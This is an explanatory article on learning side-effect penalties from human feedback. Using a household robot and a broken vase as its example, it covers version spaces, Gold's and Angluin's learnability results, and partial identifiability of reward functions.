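# What a few penalized examples leave undetermined in a learned side-effect penalty

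## Learning a penalty from outcomes a person disapproved of

A learned side-effect penalty is a rule that an AI system infers from human feedback and that lowers its score when it changes its surroundings in ways people object to. Researchers in robotics and AI safety study these penalties because people who give a system a task seldom list everything it should leave alone. Typically, a person watches the system work and marks some of what it did as unacceptable, and a learning algorithm extends those judgments to situations nobody has commented on. Because the judgments are few and usually come without reasons, quite different rules can fit all of them.

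A household robot carrying a tray from the kitchen to the living room cuts a corner and knocks a blue glass vase off a side table. The vase breaks, and the owner marks the outcome as bad.

### Agents, rewards and side effects

Designers commonly model such a robot as an agent in a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states (where the robot is, what it is carrying, whether the vase is whole) and a set of actions (move left, put down the tray). A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. If the robot receives −1 for each step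 until it arrives, its optimal policy is to take the shortest route, and a vase on that route doesn't change the total.

The example of the robot and the vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimizes it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

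A side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define it similarly in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* and leave open whether anyone minds the change. Tracks in a carpet and a broken vase are both side effects. Most of the robotics literature deals with the undesired ones, called "negative side effects".

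A penalty function assigns a number to outcomes or actions, and the designer subtracts that number from the task reward. If the penalty is 10 for breaking the vase and 1 for each step, the robot's best policy is to go around the vase as long as the detour adds fewer than ten steps.

### Why designers learn the penalty

A designer could hand-code a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall. There are many kinds of "vase", as Amodei and colleagues put it, and identifying every such disruption in advance may not be feasible. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli treat this as a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about stating compactly what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

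Some side effects that designers miss show up in products already in people's homes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, pulled in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product had reached Asia. Users also differ in which side effects they will tolerate. Some would rather have a dirty rug than wait ten times as long for a delivery.

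Hand-written penalties remain practical in narrow settings. *RLVP* (2026) describes a phone agent trained with a fixed rule engine, which deducts points as soon as the agent takes a forbidden step, such as acting without proper authentication. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for how an agent should act in a living room.

Another way to avoid listing side effects is to use a very general penalty. Turner and colleagues penalize an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue some auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. On one task built from Conway's Game of Life, their agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained on the task alone, and earned 111% of its reward. However, the penalty uses no human judgment, so it doesn't reflect which changes a particular owner dislikes.

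Amodei and colleagues also proposed learning the penalty separately from the task. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so what one learns about furniture might transfer to the other.

The same concern now arises for language-model agents that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained variants learned to ask the user when it was unclear which contact a task meant.

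### From labels to penalties

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a full procedure for learning a penalty from feedback. It covers only side effects that appear immediately after an action and always follow from the same action in the same state. The side effects must also be tolerable, neither dangerous nor an obstacle to the task. The robot starts with a working model of its task and no information about what people mind.

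The robot begins by collecting feedback. In one format, it picks a state and an action at random and asks a person to approve or disapprove. An approved action gets a penalty of 0, and a disapproved one gets a fixed penalty, which the researchers set to the largest penalty in the problem.

The robot then generalizes from the answers using a random forest, which predicts a penalty for every state and action, including those nobody has judged. The forest averages the predictions of a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions about their features. A feature is a property of an outcome that the learner can represent, such as "the object is glass" or "the floor here is a rug".

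The robot then plans again with the predicted penalties in its model, still giving the task priority. The planner computes the best reward obtainable on the task, considers only policies that fall short of it by no more than a set amount, called the slack, and picks the one with the lowest penalty. When a route without side effects exists and the robot knows which actions cause them, it can find the smallest slack that permits such a route by solving the task once with all actions allowed and once with the damaging ones removed, then taking the difference between the two best rewards.

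One test has the robot push a box across a 15-by-15 grid, with a penalty of 10 for one type of surface and 5 for another. With 500 random queries, approval labels from a strict judge were enough to reduce the damage significantly. Labels from a lenient judge, who approved mild damage, helped less because they contained no information about that damage.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, allow for finer labels. Their scheme sorts actions into those with no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. A random forest classifier predicts one of the three labels for each state and action, and the labels then become penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The robot optimizes a weighted sum:

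R(s, a) = θ₁ R_T(s, a) + θ₂ R̂_N(s, a)

Here s is a state, a is an action, R_T is the task reward, and R̂_N is the learned estimate of the penalty. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ set the relative importance of the reward and the penalty, and both equal 1 in the experiments. If the penalty is treated as a reward, it must be negative. The experiments use costs throughout, so a penalty of 5 or 10 is added to the cost of moving. Unlike the slack method, the sum does not automatically give the task priority, and a large enough penalty outweighs any fixed gain in speed.

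The paper's main contribution is adaptive feedback selection, a method for collecting the labels. The robot clusters states with similar features and asks more questions in the clusters where people's answers differed most from its earlier predictions. It also chooses the form of each question by weighing the information it expects to gain against the effort for the person and the chance of getting no answer.

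The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), reports a trial with 30 people and a robot arm that delivered a plush toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles. The average penalty was 3.83 with the full method, 11.55 when the robot chose which states to ask about at random, and 10.50 when it relied on demonstrations alone. Choosing questions well clearly reduced the average penalty, at least among features the designers had already picked out.

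### What the labels leave to the designers

In both procedures, people label an action in a state without identifying which property of the state made it objectionable. The labels therefore determine the penalty only in the cases people judged, and only as far as they are accurate. In all other cases, the penalty depends on which features the designers supplied and how the forest uses them.

In Anand and Saisubramanian's vase test, a state consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether a vase is present, and whether the floor is carpeted. Breaking a vase counts as mild on carpet and severe on a hard floor. The forest trains only on the vase and carpet features. Vases in this world have no colour or material, so the designers had already determined, before anyone gave a label, that a penalty for breaking one vase on a hard floor would extend to every other vase on a hard floor.

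In the robot arm trial, the state description records whether an obstacle is present and whether it is fragile. A glass vase is recorded as a fragile obstacle, so what the robot learns from it can also apply to anything else marked fragile. Two sensible choices of features thus lead to different learned rules from much the same mishap.

Saisubramanian and colleagues explicitly assume that the state description is rich enough to learn about the side effect, and they tested what happens when it isn't. In the box-pushing task, they removed the surface type, so the random forest could learn only from whether the robot was pushing the box. It could not distinguish pushing the box over a rug from pushing it over bare floor. The same description can then have conflicting labels, and the robot became worse at avoiding damage.

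Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the robot's model has everything the task requires and lacks details unrelated to it. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the need for a rich description, because a robot can carry a tray without knowing a vase's colour or material. Klassen and colleagues note that a model may lack the vocabulary to describe some side effect, and then a person cannot directly make avoiding it part of the goal. Adding features solves this problem, but each one is another property on which the forest might base its penalty.

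The labels can be unreliable because several feedback formats record judgments the person never made. If the owner stops the robot and steers it to the left of the side table, the correction format labels "left" acceptable and every other action in that state unacceptable, although going right might have been just as good. Comparing the robot's plan with a demonstration introduces a similar error and gives no information about states the demonstration did not visit. When a person ranks two actions, the one not picked is labeled unacceptable even if both were safe. Simple approval avoids these errors, but it does not record severity, and people may find it hard to judge a single action out of context.

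The feedback format also affects where labels are collected. Random queries are spread over the whole state space, while a robot that explores for itself mostly collects labels near its usual route. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that the resulting behaviour differed between formats. The narrow coverage did little harm in their tests, since the states near the usual route are often the ones that matter for the task. It would do more harm if the task changed or the furniture were rearranged.

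Anand and Saisubramanian assume that human feedback, when it arrives, is immediate and accurate. The 2026 version lists biased feedback as an open problem.

### One broken vase and three rules

Suppose now that the labels are accurate and the description is rich. The robot can register what an object is, what it is made of, what colour it is, and whether the robot touched it or broke it. It has one penalized example, the blue glass vase in pieces. It also has a permitted example, an outcome the owner marked as acceptable or can be presumed to accept: on an earlier trip the robot pushed a brown wooden stool aside. The owner may have had any of these rules in mind:

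- do not break glass
- do not break vases
- do not touch blue objects

All of them penalize the broken vase and permit the moved stool. They give different results for a clear drinking glass that the robot might break, a white ceramic vase, and a blue cushion lying in the robot's way.

A random forest still produces a penalty for each of these cases. Take a simplified forest in which every tree trains on both examples and can use only three features: whether glass broke, whether a vase broke, and whether the robot touched something blue. Each feature alone separates the vase from the stool. If the trees break ties at random, about a third of them will rely on each feature. For a broken drinking glass, a third of the trees then predict a penalty of 10 and the rest predict 0. A forest that averages these predictions, as in the 2022 procedure, gives about 3.3. A classifier that takes the majority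 vote, as in the later procedure, gives 0. Pushing the blue cushion aside gets the same two penalties, although an owner who cares only about glass would not mind it.

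## How many penalties fit the same few examples

The rules about glass, vases and blue objects are three of the many that fit the broken vase and the moved stool. The others are easier to count in a world small enough that we can list every outcome.

Suppose the robot touches an object and records four yes/no features: whether the object broke, whether it is glass, whether it is a vase, and whether it is blue. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes. The broken blue glass vase has all four features, and the brown wooden stool that the robot pushed aside has none. To keep the counting simple, assume every penalty has the same size, so a penalty function is a list of the outcomes it penalizes.

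A candidate is a penalty function that agrees with every example seen so far, and the candidate set contains all the candidates. A separating case is an outcome on which two candidates disagree. "Do not break glass" and "do not break vases" have four separating cases among the 16 outcomes: breaking a glass object that isn't a vase, or a vase that isn't glass, where either object may be blue or not. If we add "do not touch blue objects", all three rules agree on only six outcomes.

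Machine-learning researchers call the set of candidates that fit the examples a version space. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a method that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. In this literature, a "positive" example is an instance of the concept being learned. Here the concept is "what the owner objects to", so the positive examples are the penalized ones.

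### If any pattern of penalties is possible

There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to divide 16 outcomes into penalized and unpenalized ones. Labelling the broken vase settles one outcome and leaves 15 open, so 2^15 = 32,768 candidates remain. Labelling the moved stool as well halves that to 16,384. In general, n distinct labelled outcomes leave 2^(16−n) candidates.

Each label halves the number of candidate penalties, but the robot learns nothing about outcomes nobody has labelled. For every candidate that penalizes breaking a clear drinking glass, another permits it and is otherwise identical. Exactly half the candidates therefore penalize that outcome, however many other outcomes the owner has labelled. After 15 labels, two candidates remain, and they differ only on the one unlabelled outcome. Labelling that outcome leaves a single candidate, although some rewards stay ambiguous even with unlimited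 data.

Repeating an example rules out no candidates. If the robot breaks a second blue glass vase and the owner objects again, the outcome has the same four features as before, and every remaining candidate already penalizes it. The count stays at 32,768 no matter how many times the owner objects to this outcome.

More features or finer labels make the number of candidates much larger. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 outcomes, and one penalized example leaves 2^1023 candidates. If the owner can label each of the original 16 outcomes harmless, mild or severe, one labeled example leaves 3^15 candidates, or about 14 million.

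### If the rule must be a list of required features

A designer can reduce the number of possible rules by restricting their form. Suppose every rule penalizes a touch when all the features on a list are present, and the list is drawn from the four features. "Do not break glass" has the list *broke, glass*, and "do not touch blue objects" has the list *blue*. The list can also be empty, which means "penalize every touch". Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 16 such rules.

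The designer's restriction allows 16 rules, and the broken blue glass vase fits all of them because it has every feature a rule could require. The drop from 32,768 candidates to 16 therefore comes entirely from the restriction.

Further examples help if they differ from the vase in the right ways. When the owner penalizes breaking a green glass vase, every rule that requires *blue* fails, and eight remain. Penalizing a broken clear drinking glass removes the rules that require *vase*, which leaves four:

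- penalize every touch
- penalize breaking anything
- penalize touching glass
- penalize breaking glass

The table continues the sequence with two permitted examples.

| Outcome | Owner's label | Candidates if any pattern is possible | Candidates if the rule lists required features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue glass vase, broken | penalized | 32,768 | 16 |
| Green glass vase, broken | penalized | 16,384 | 8 |
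| Clear drinking glass, broken | penalized | 8,192 | 4 |
| Clear drinking glass, moved but unbroken | permitted | 4,096 | 2 |
| White ceramic mug, broken | permitted | 2,048 | 1 |

Five labels are enough to single out "do not break glass" under the restriction, but without it more than two thousand candidates fit the same labels. Computer scientists call such a restriction a language bias. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* contrasts it with the bias of decision-tree learning, where every rule can be expressed and the learner prefers those with smaller trees. The choice of features raises the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about which properties support predictions.

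A restriction can also exclude the rule the owner has in mind. Suppose she objects to breaking anything that is glass or a vase. She penalizes a broken drinking glass and a broken ceramic vase, and she permits a broken mug. The glass and the vase share only the feature of being broken, so the rule can require nothing more, and it then penalizes the mug too. No candidate rule fits all three examples. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* points out that a version space can easily collapse like this. The designer at least learns that a label or the form of the rule is wrong, which would go unnoticed if a wrong restriction still fit the examples.

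### What disapproval cannot rule out

The rule "penalize every touch" fits any penalized example, so an owner who only disapproves can never give the robot a reason to drop it, no matter how many objects the robot breaks. A single permitted example, such as the moved stool, eliminates the rule. The stool eliminates no other rule, because any rule that requires at least one of the four features already permits moving it.

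A permitted example rules out more candidate penalties when it has more features. In the table, the owner lets the robot move an unbroken drinking glass, which rules out both "penalize every touch" and "penalize touching glass". She then doesn't mind the broken mug, which also rules out "penalize breaking anything".

A penalized example therefore eliminates rules that penalize too little, while a permitted example eliminates rules that penalize too much. Mitchell's algorithm uses this to represent a version space compactly, storing only the most general and most specific candidates, since all the others lie between them. After the broken blue vase, the most specific candidate is "do not break blue glass vases" and the most general is "penalize every touch". Further penalized examples broaden the most specific candidate and permitted examples narrow the most general one, until the two meet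 at "do not break glass" in the table.

A still more specific possibility is that the owner cares only about this vase, perhaps because it was a wedding present. Adding the feature "it is this particular vase" adds two rules, "do not touch this vase" and "do not break this vase". Permitting actions on other objects cannot eliminate either rule, so the owner has to penalize something else, such as breaking the green vase.

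If she meant only this vase, the rule no longer protects anything, because the vase is already broken. A robot that adopts this reading by mistake will behave as if the accident had never happened.

### Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition

The theory of learning from positive examples alone grew out of the question of how children learn language. They mostly hear correct sentences, and nobody gives them a list of incorrect ones. In 1967 E. Mark Gold modelled a language as a set of strings and asked when a learner could work out which language it was hearing.

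The learner starts with a class of possible languages. It receives strings from one of them in a sequence that includes every string of the language at least once, in any order and with any number of repeats. Gold called such a sequence a text. After each string, the learner names a language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct answer. To identify the class, it has to do this for every text of every language in the class. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

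In the robot's case, a string corresponds to an outcome, a language to the set of outcomes that a rule penalizes, and a text to a sequence of penalized examples in which every kind of penalized outcome eventually appears. By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify in the limit, from text, a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, quotes the original wording and gives a short proof that also covers some much smaller classes.

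The proof carries over to a house with an endless supply of numbered objects. For every n, let rule n be "do not break objects 1 to n", and add one more rule, "do not break anything". Suppose an owner wants to defeat a particular learner. She repeatedly penalizes breaking object 1 until the learner guesses rule 1, then includes object 2 until it guesses rule 2, and so on. If the learner never guesses some rule n, she never goes beyond object n, and the learner fails to identify rule n. If it guesses each rule in turn, she eventually penalizes breaking every object, so the correct rule is "do not break anything", but the learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on that rule.

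Johnson stresses that the theorem covers every learner, whatever its biases or memory limits. The difficulty comes from rules nested inside broader rules, not from the number of rules. If no two rules penalized the same outcome, one example would identify the right rule, even among infinitely many.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a class of languages is identifiable in the limit from text if and only if every language L in the class has a finite subset T such that no language L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L. The set T, called a tell-tale, rules out every narrower alternative to L. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in this form, for countable classes and for learners with unlimited computing power. If the learner must be a computer program, some procedure also has to list the members of each tell-tale, as *Learning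 Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) explains. In the house of numbered objects, "do not break anything" has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of broken objects also fits "do not break objects 1 to n" for a large enough n.

A world with 16 outcomes has only finitely many rules, and Gold proved that every finite class is identifiable in the limit, as *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) notes. His impossibility result therefore does not apply directly here. Among the rules that list required features, "do not break glass" has a tell-tale with a single member, the broken clear drinking glass. Once the owner penalizes that outcome, every narrower rule is ruled out. A learner that always picks the narrowest remaining rule, a strategy Lange and colleagues call the subset principle, will then be right without any permitted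 example. If any pattern is possible, however, the tell-tale consists of all four outcomes in which glass breaks, because leaving one out would allow a narrower pattern.

This guarantee requires a text, which means the robot must eventually cause every kind of damage the owner objects to. A robot that follows the subset principle starts with "do not break blue glass vases" and learns that she also objects to breaking drinking glasses by breaking one. If it starts with a broad rule instead, her glasses are safer, but it may avoid harmless actions indefinitely, since no penalty can show that a rule is too broad.

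Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) encounter that last problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where they ask whether a detector trained only on true statements can learn to recognize false ones. Any language that strictly contains the correct one is consistent with every positive example. This problem doesn't depend on infinite classes or clever adversaries.

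A learner also cannot be certain of success after any fixed number of examples. Johnson makes this argument with two overlapping languages. However many examples the learner sees, they may all come from the overlap and so fit both languages. Similarly, "do not break glass" and "do not break vases" both forbid breaking a glass vase, and glass vases may well be the only glass the robot ever knocks over.

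Johnson is sceptical of applying Gold's theorem to real children, because the theorem counts a learner as a failure if even a very strange sequence of examples misleads it. The same caution applies to the robot, because an owner who comments on ordinary accidents isn't arranging them to defeat a learning algorithm. Her choice of what to comment on may also be informative.

Permitted examples change the result. A learner with unlimited computing power can identify any countable class of languages from what Gold called an informant, a sequence that eventually covers every string and labels each as inside or outside the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a simple strategy for the classes in Gold's theorem. The learner keeps guessing the infinite language until a negative example contradicts it, then considers only the finite languages. For the robot, this means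 treating all breakage as forbidden until the owner accepts a broken mug. Karbasi and colleagues similarly find that their detector can succeed for every countable collection when given labelled false statements, but fails for most collections without them.

Allowing several guesses sometimes helps. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, let the learner submit k guesses and require only that one be right. In a household version of one of their examples, the robot must either touch nothing or touch nothing except one exempt object. One guess isn't enough to identify the rule, but two are. The learner always lists "touch nothing" and adds a rule exempting the first object, in some fixed order, that the owner has not yet penalized. If the rule may also exempt two objects, two guesses are no longer enough. In general, k guesses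 work exactly when the class of possible rules can be split into k classes that are each identifiable with one guess. A robot with two guesses still has to decide whether to touch the object that only one of them exempts.

### Noise, sampling error, vagueness and unsettled views

All the counts so far assume that the labels are correct. Label noise occurs when, for example, the owner presses the wrong button or blames the robot for something the cat did. A wrong label can eliminate the rule she meant, whereas in the vase example that rule is always among the candidates. Repeating the same examples often helps against noise, because a slip is unlikely to recur every time, but it can't show whether she meant "glass" or "vase".

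Noise can create ambiguity, though. Suppose the robot may touch exactly one of infinitely many objects. If every penalty is correct, a learner can identify that object because it is the only one that never appears among the penalized examples. Li and colleagues show that one wrong example can prevent this. The owner may then appear to penalize every object, and the learner cannot tell from the sequence which penalty was the mistake.

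Sampling error arises when a learner estimates something from a limited number of random cases. If the owner minds scuffed rugs only on some days, a thousand observations give a much better estimate of how often than ten do. But more observations from the same house don't help with the vase if all the glass there is blue vases. Charikar and colleagues prove a general version of this distinction for positive examples drawn independently at random. If a class of languages is identifiable, the probability of a wrong guess can fall exponentially with the number of examples, but if it isn't, no learner can make that probability go to zero for every language in the class.

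Vagueness concerns the boundary of a single concept. An owner who has said "do not break vases" may still be unsure whether a tall tumbler with tulips in it counts as one. The four features here are assumed to have sharp boundaries, but the robot still can't tell which of them matter. Even a perfect definition of "vase" wouldn't help it choose between a rule about vases and a rule about glass.

The owner may also have no settled view. Perhaps she was just upset about the vase and has never considered whether she would mind a broken drinking glass. In that case, the candidate rules still fit what she has said so far, but the learner would be wrong to assume she already had one of them in mind. Asking her may lead her to form an opinion, and she might have formed a different one on another day or in answer to another question.

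A few questions can help tell these situations apart. If the owner immediately says she would mind a broken drinking glass, and says so again a week later, she has a settled rule that covers the case and the robot lacked the information. If her answers to the same clear question vary, noise or an unsettled view is more likely. If she hesitates only over the tumbler, that suggests her rule is vague.

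### Candidates that agree about everything in the house

Having many penalties that fit the same examples does no harm in itself. Two of them lead to different behaviour only if the robot might encounter a case that they score differently, and many houses contain very few such cases.

Suppose that every object within the robot's reach is either a blue glass vase or a brown wooden stool. Then only four of the 16 outcomes can occur, because the robot can only move or break a vase, or move or break a stool. The owner has labelled all four and penalizes only breaking a vase. If a rule can penalize any set of outcomes, 4,096 candidates fit these labels. If a rule must be a list of required features, seven fit. Each requires that the object broke and that it had at least one of the features *glass*, *vase* and *blue*. All the candidates lead to the same behaviour in this house, so the robot can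 use any of them without making a mistake.

Then the owner buys a set of clear drinking glasses. Of the seven rules, only "do not break glass" penalizes breaking one. If she buys a white ceramic vase instead, only "do not break vases" penalizes breaking it. If she buys a blue glass bowl, three rules penalize breaking it and four allow it. The robot's record in the old house was perfect under all seven rules, so it provides no evidence about which one to follow now.

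## What reward-learning theory proves about ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of rules that agree in one house and disagree in another. It examines what unlimited data of one kind leaves undetermined about a reward function, and whether that ambiguity matters for the reward function's intended use. The results are about rewards, so a penalty of 10 appears here as a reward of −10.

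### Data sources and uses

Here a reward function R assigns a number to every transition (s, a, s′), where s′ is the state that follows, so the reward can also depend on the result of an action. Skalse and colleagues model a data source as a function f of the true reward R. The learner observes f(R), which might be all the labels a person would give or the way she would behave. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce the same data, so no amount of data is enough to distinguish them.

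The invariance partition of f groups together all rewards that produce the same data. The learner can find out which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is. When the group has more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable from that kind of data.

A use of the learned reward is also a function, g. For example, g(R) could be the best policy under R in a particular house. The use g tolerates the ambiguity of the data source f if

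f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Let f return the owner's labels for the four outcomes that can occur in the old house. There are 16 possible sets of labels, so f sorts the 65,536 penalty functions into 16 groups of 4,096. "Do not break glass" and "do not break vases" are in the same group. If g is the robot's best behaviour in the old house, g tolerates this ambiguity, because all members of a group assign the same penalties there. If g is instead the best behaviour once drinking glasses stand in the robot's way, g does not tolerate it, because the robot walks around a glass under the first rule but may knock it over under the second.

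The same definition can be used to rank data sources by ambiguity. Anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f. For example, if the owner grades damage as mild or severe but the software stores only "disapproved", nobody can recover the grades from the stored data. Two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Unfortunately, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same.

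### Three changes that data can miss

Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the owner's reward is −10 when the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the potential is 0 while the vase is whole and 10 once it is broken. Shaping changes the reward at the break to −10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = −1, and the reward on every later step to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The single penalty of 10 becomes a penalty of 1 per step forever, but the discounted total is still 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

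Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every s and a

The average weights the reward for each possible next state S′ by that state's probability. Suppose the vase breaks one time in ten when the robot squeezes past the side table. A reward of −10 for a break and 0 otherwise averages −1. A reward of +8 for a break and −2 otherwise also averages −1, even though the broken vase now earns the higher reward. A robot that plans by expected reward will value squeezing past equally under both.

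A mask leaves the reward free on some set X of transitions and fixes it everywhere else:

R₁(s, a, s′) = R₂(s, a, s′) for every (s, a, s′) outside X

If X contains every case that separates "do not break glass" from "do not break vases", a mask of X can turn one rule into the other. The theorems use two particular sets, the impossible transitions and the unreachable transitions. An impossible transition, such as a broken vase reassembling itself, has probability zero. An unreachable transition never occurs on any path from the robot's starting states. For example, breaking a drinking glass is unreachable in a house that has none.

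### What each kind of data leaves open

| What the learner observes, in unlimited amounts | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping and redistribution |
| Noisily rational behaviour in every state | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisily rational behaviour along trajectories | Shaping, redistribution and a mask of unreachable transitions |
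| Exact total reward of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every starting state, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of behaviour | A mask of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | At least the overall scale of the rewards, and a mask of impossible transitions |

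The first three rows cover inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what a person does. An optimal demonstrator always chooses a best action. If the owner takes a detour around the vase that adds three steps, and each step has a reward of −1, the penalty for breaking the vase must be more than 3 (ignoring discounting), but penalties of 5 and 50 explain the detour equally well. This inference also assumes that she takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Otherwise she might have been indifferent between the two routes, and a reward of zero everywhere would also fit. Constraint inference, which learns forbidden actions from demonstrations, uses detours in a similar way.

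A noisily rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β A\*(s, a)), where A\* is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones, and β sets how reliably the person avoids mistakes. An owner with a penalty of 5 will cut the corner more often than one with a penalty of 50. Her mistakes therefore give information about the size of the penalty that perfect behaviour would not.

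Comparisons work similarly. The owner sees two pieces of behaviour, ζ₁ and ζ₂, and says which is better. If G is the total discounted reward of each, the usual model gives the probability that she prefers ζ₂ as

exp(βG(ζ₂)) / (exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))).

If the person giving feedback prefers breaking the vase to nothing happening with probability p, the reward for breaking it is (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)), where β measures how consistently she prefers the higher reward. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can measure p exactly and repeat the calculation for every possible transition, so noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments leave little of the reward undetermined. But when β is 1 and the reward is −10, she would prefer the break only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a real learner might never observe that preference.

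If she never makes a mistake, her comparisons reveal only the order of her preferences. Knowing that she prefers a scuffed rug to a broken vase may not be enough to determine whether she prefers a guaranteed scuff to a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase. In some environments, error-free comparisons cannot rule out any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero rewards at zero.

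### Masks and the vase

Every row of the table leaves the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. Of all the objects Skalse and colleagues analyse, only the reward function itself determines those rewards.

A mask is the closest match to the vase problem, because the glass rule and the vase rule differ in the penalties they assign to outcomes the owner hasn't judged. After the owner labels the broken blue glass vase, 32,768 candidates remain, and these are exactly the penalty functions that a mask of the 15 other outcomes can produce.

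In the theorems, though, the masked transitions are ones that cannot occur. A drinking glass may be within the robot's reach even if the owner hasn't seen one break yet. If the house has drinking glasses, unlimited labels would determine the penalty for breaking one. If it has none, the theorems apply directly, and no number of labels would determine that penalty.

Learning from optimal demonstrations is closer to the situation of a robot with little data. An optimal demonstrator may visit only a small part of the house, even if she could go anywhere. Elsewhere the reward is almost unconstrained, because it only has to be consistent with her decision not to go there.

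### Why shaping does no harm in the same house

Shaping cannot turn the glass rule into the vase rule. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, the later ones cancel in the same way, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Since the robot can't change where it starts, shaping changes every plan's total by the same amount, and breaking a glass remains worse than leaving it alone by the same margin as before.

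A planner can therefore use any shaped version of the true reward in the house where it learned. Redistribution is also harmless there because it preserves the average reward of every action, and a mask of transitions that never occur is harmless too. In a fixed environment, every kind of data in the table except error-free comparisons always contains enough information to compute an optimal policy.

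*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that noisily rational behaviour determines the order of all policies, from best to worst, which optimal behaviour generally doesn't. This matters if the robot fails to find the best route. Suppose it misses the three-step detour and must either break the vase or take a twenty-step detour. With a penalty of 5 it should break the vase, and with a penalty of 50 it should take the detour, although both penalties fit the owner's demonstration.

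### When the dynamics change

The shaped penalty for the vase was equivalent to the original one only because nobody could clean up the pieces. If the robot gets a dustpan, sweeping up gains nothing when the owner's reward is −10 at the moment of breaking, but it ends the penalty when the reward is −1 for every step with glass on the floor. An exactly shaped reward would cancel this advantage by giving a reward of −10 for cleaning up, but cleaning up was impossible when the robot learned, so its data did not constrain that reward.

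Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for redistribution. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities where the robot learns and τ₂ those where it acts. Take any true reward R₁ and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. Then there is a reward R₂, produced from R₁ by redistribution under τ₁, such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a), with S′ drawn from τ₂(s, a),

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. In other words, a reward can fit the training data perfectly and have any expected value at all wherever the dynamics have changed, even slightly.

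The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action. One keeps the average under the old probabilities unchanged, and the other sets the average under the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

Suppose the owner moves the side table and the chance of breaking the vase while squeezing past rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Her reward is still −10 for a break and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward of squeezing past falls from −1 to −2. Let x be the learned reward for a break and y the learned reward for no break. To make squeezing past look worth +5 in the new layout, solve

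0.1x + 0.9y = −1
0.2x + 0.8y = 5

The solution is x = 53 and y = −7. This reward is indistinguishable from hers in the old layout, but in the new one it would make the robot go past the vase on purpose.

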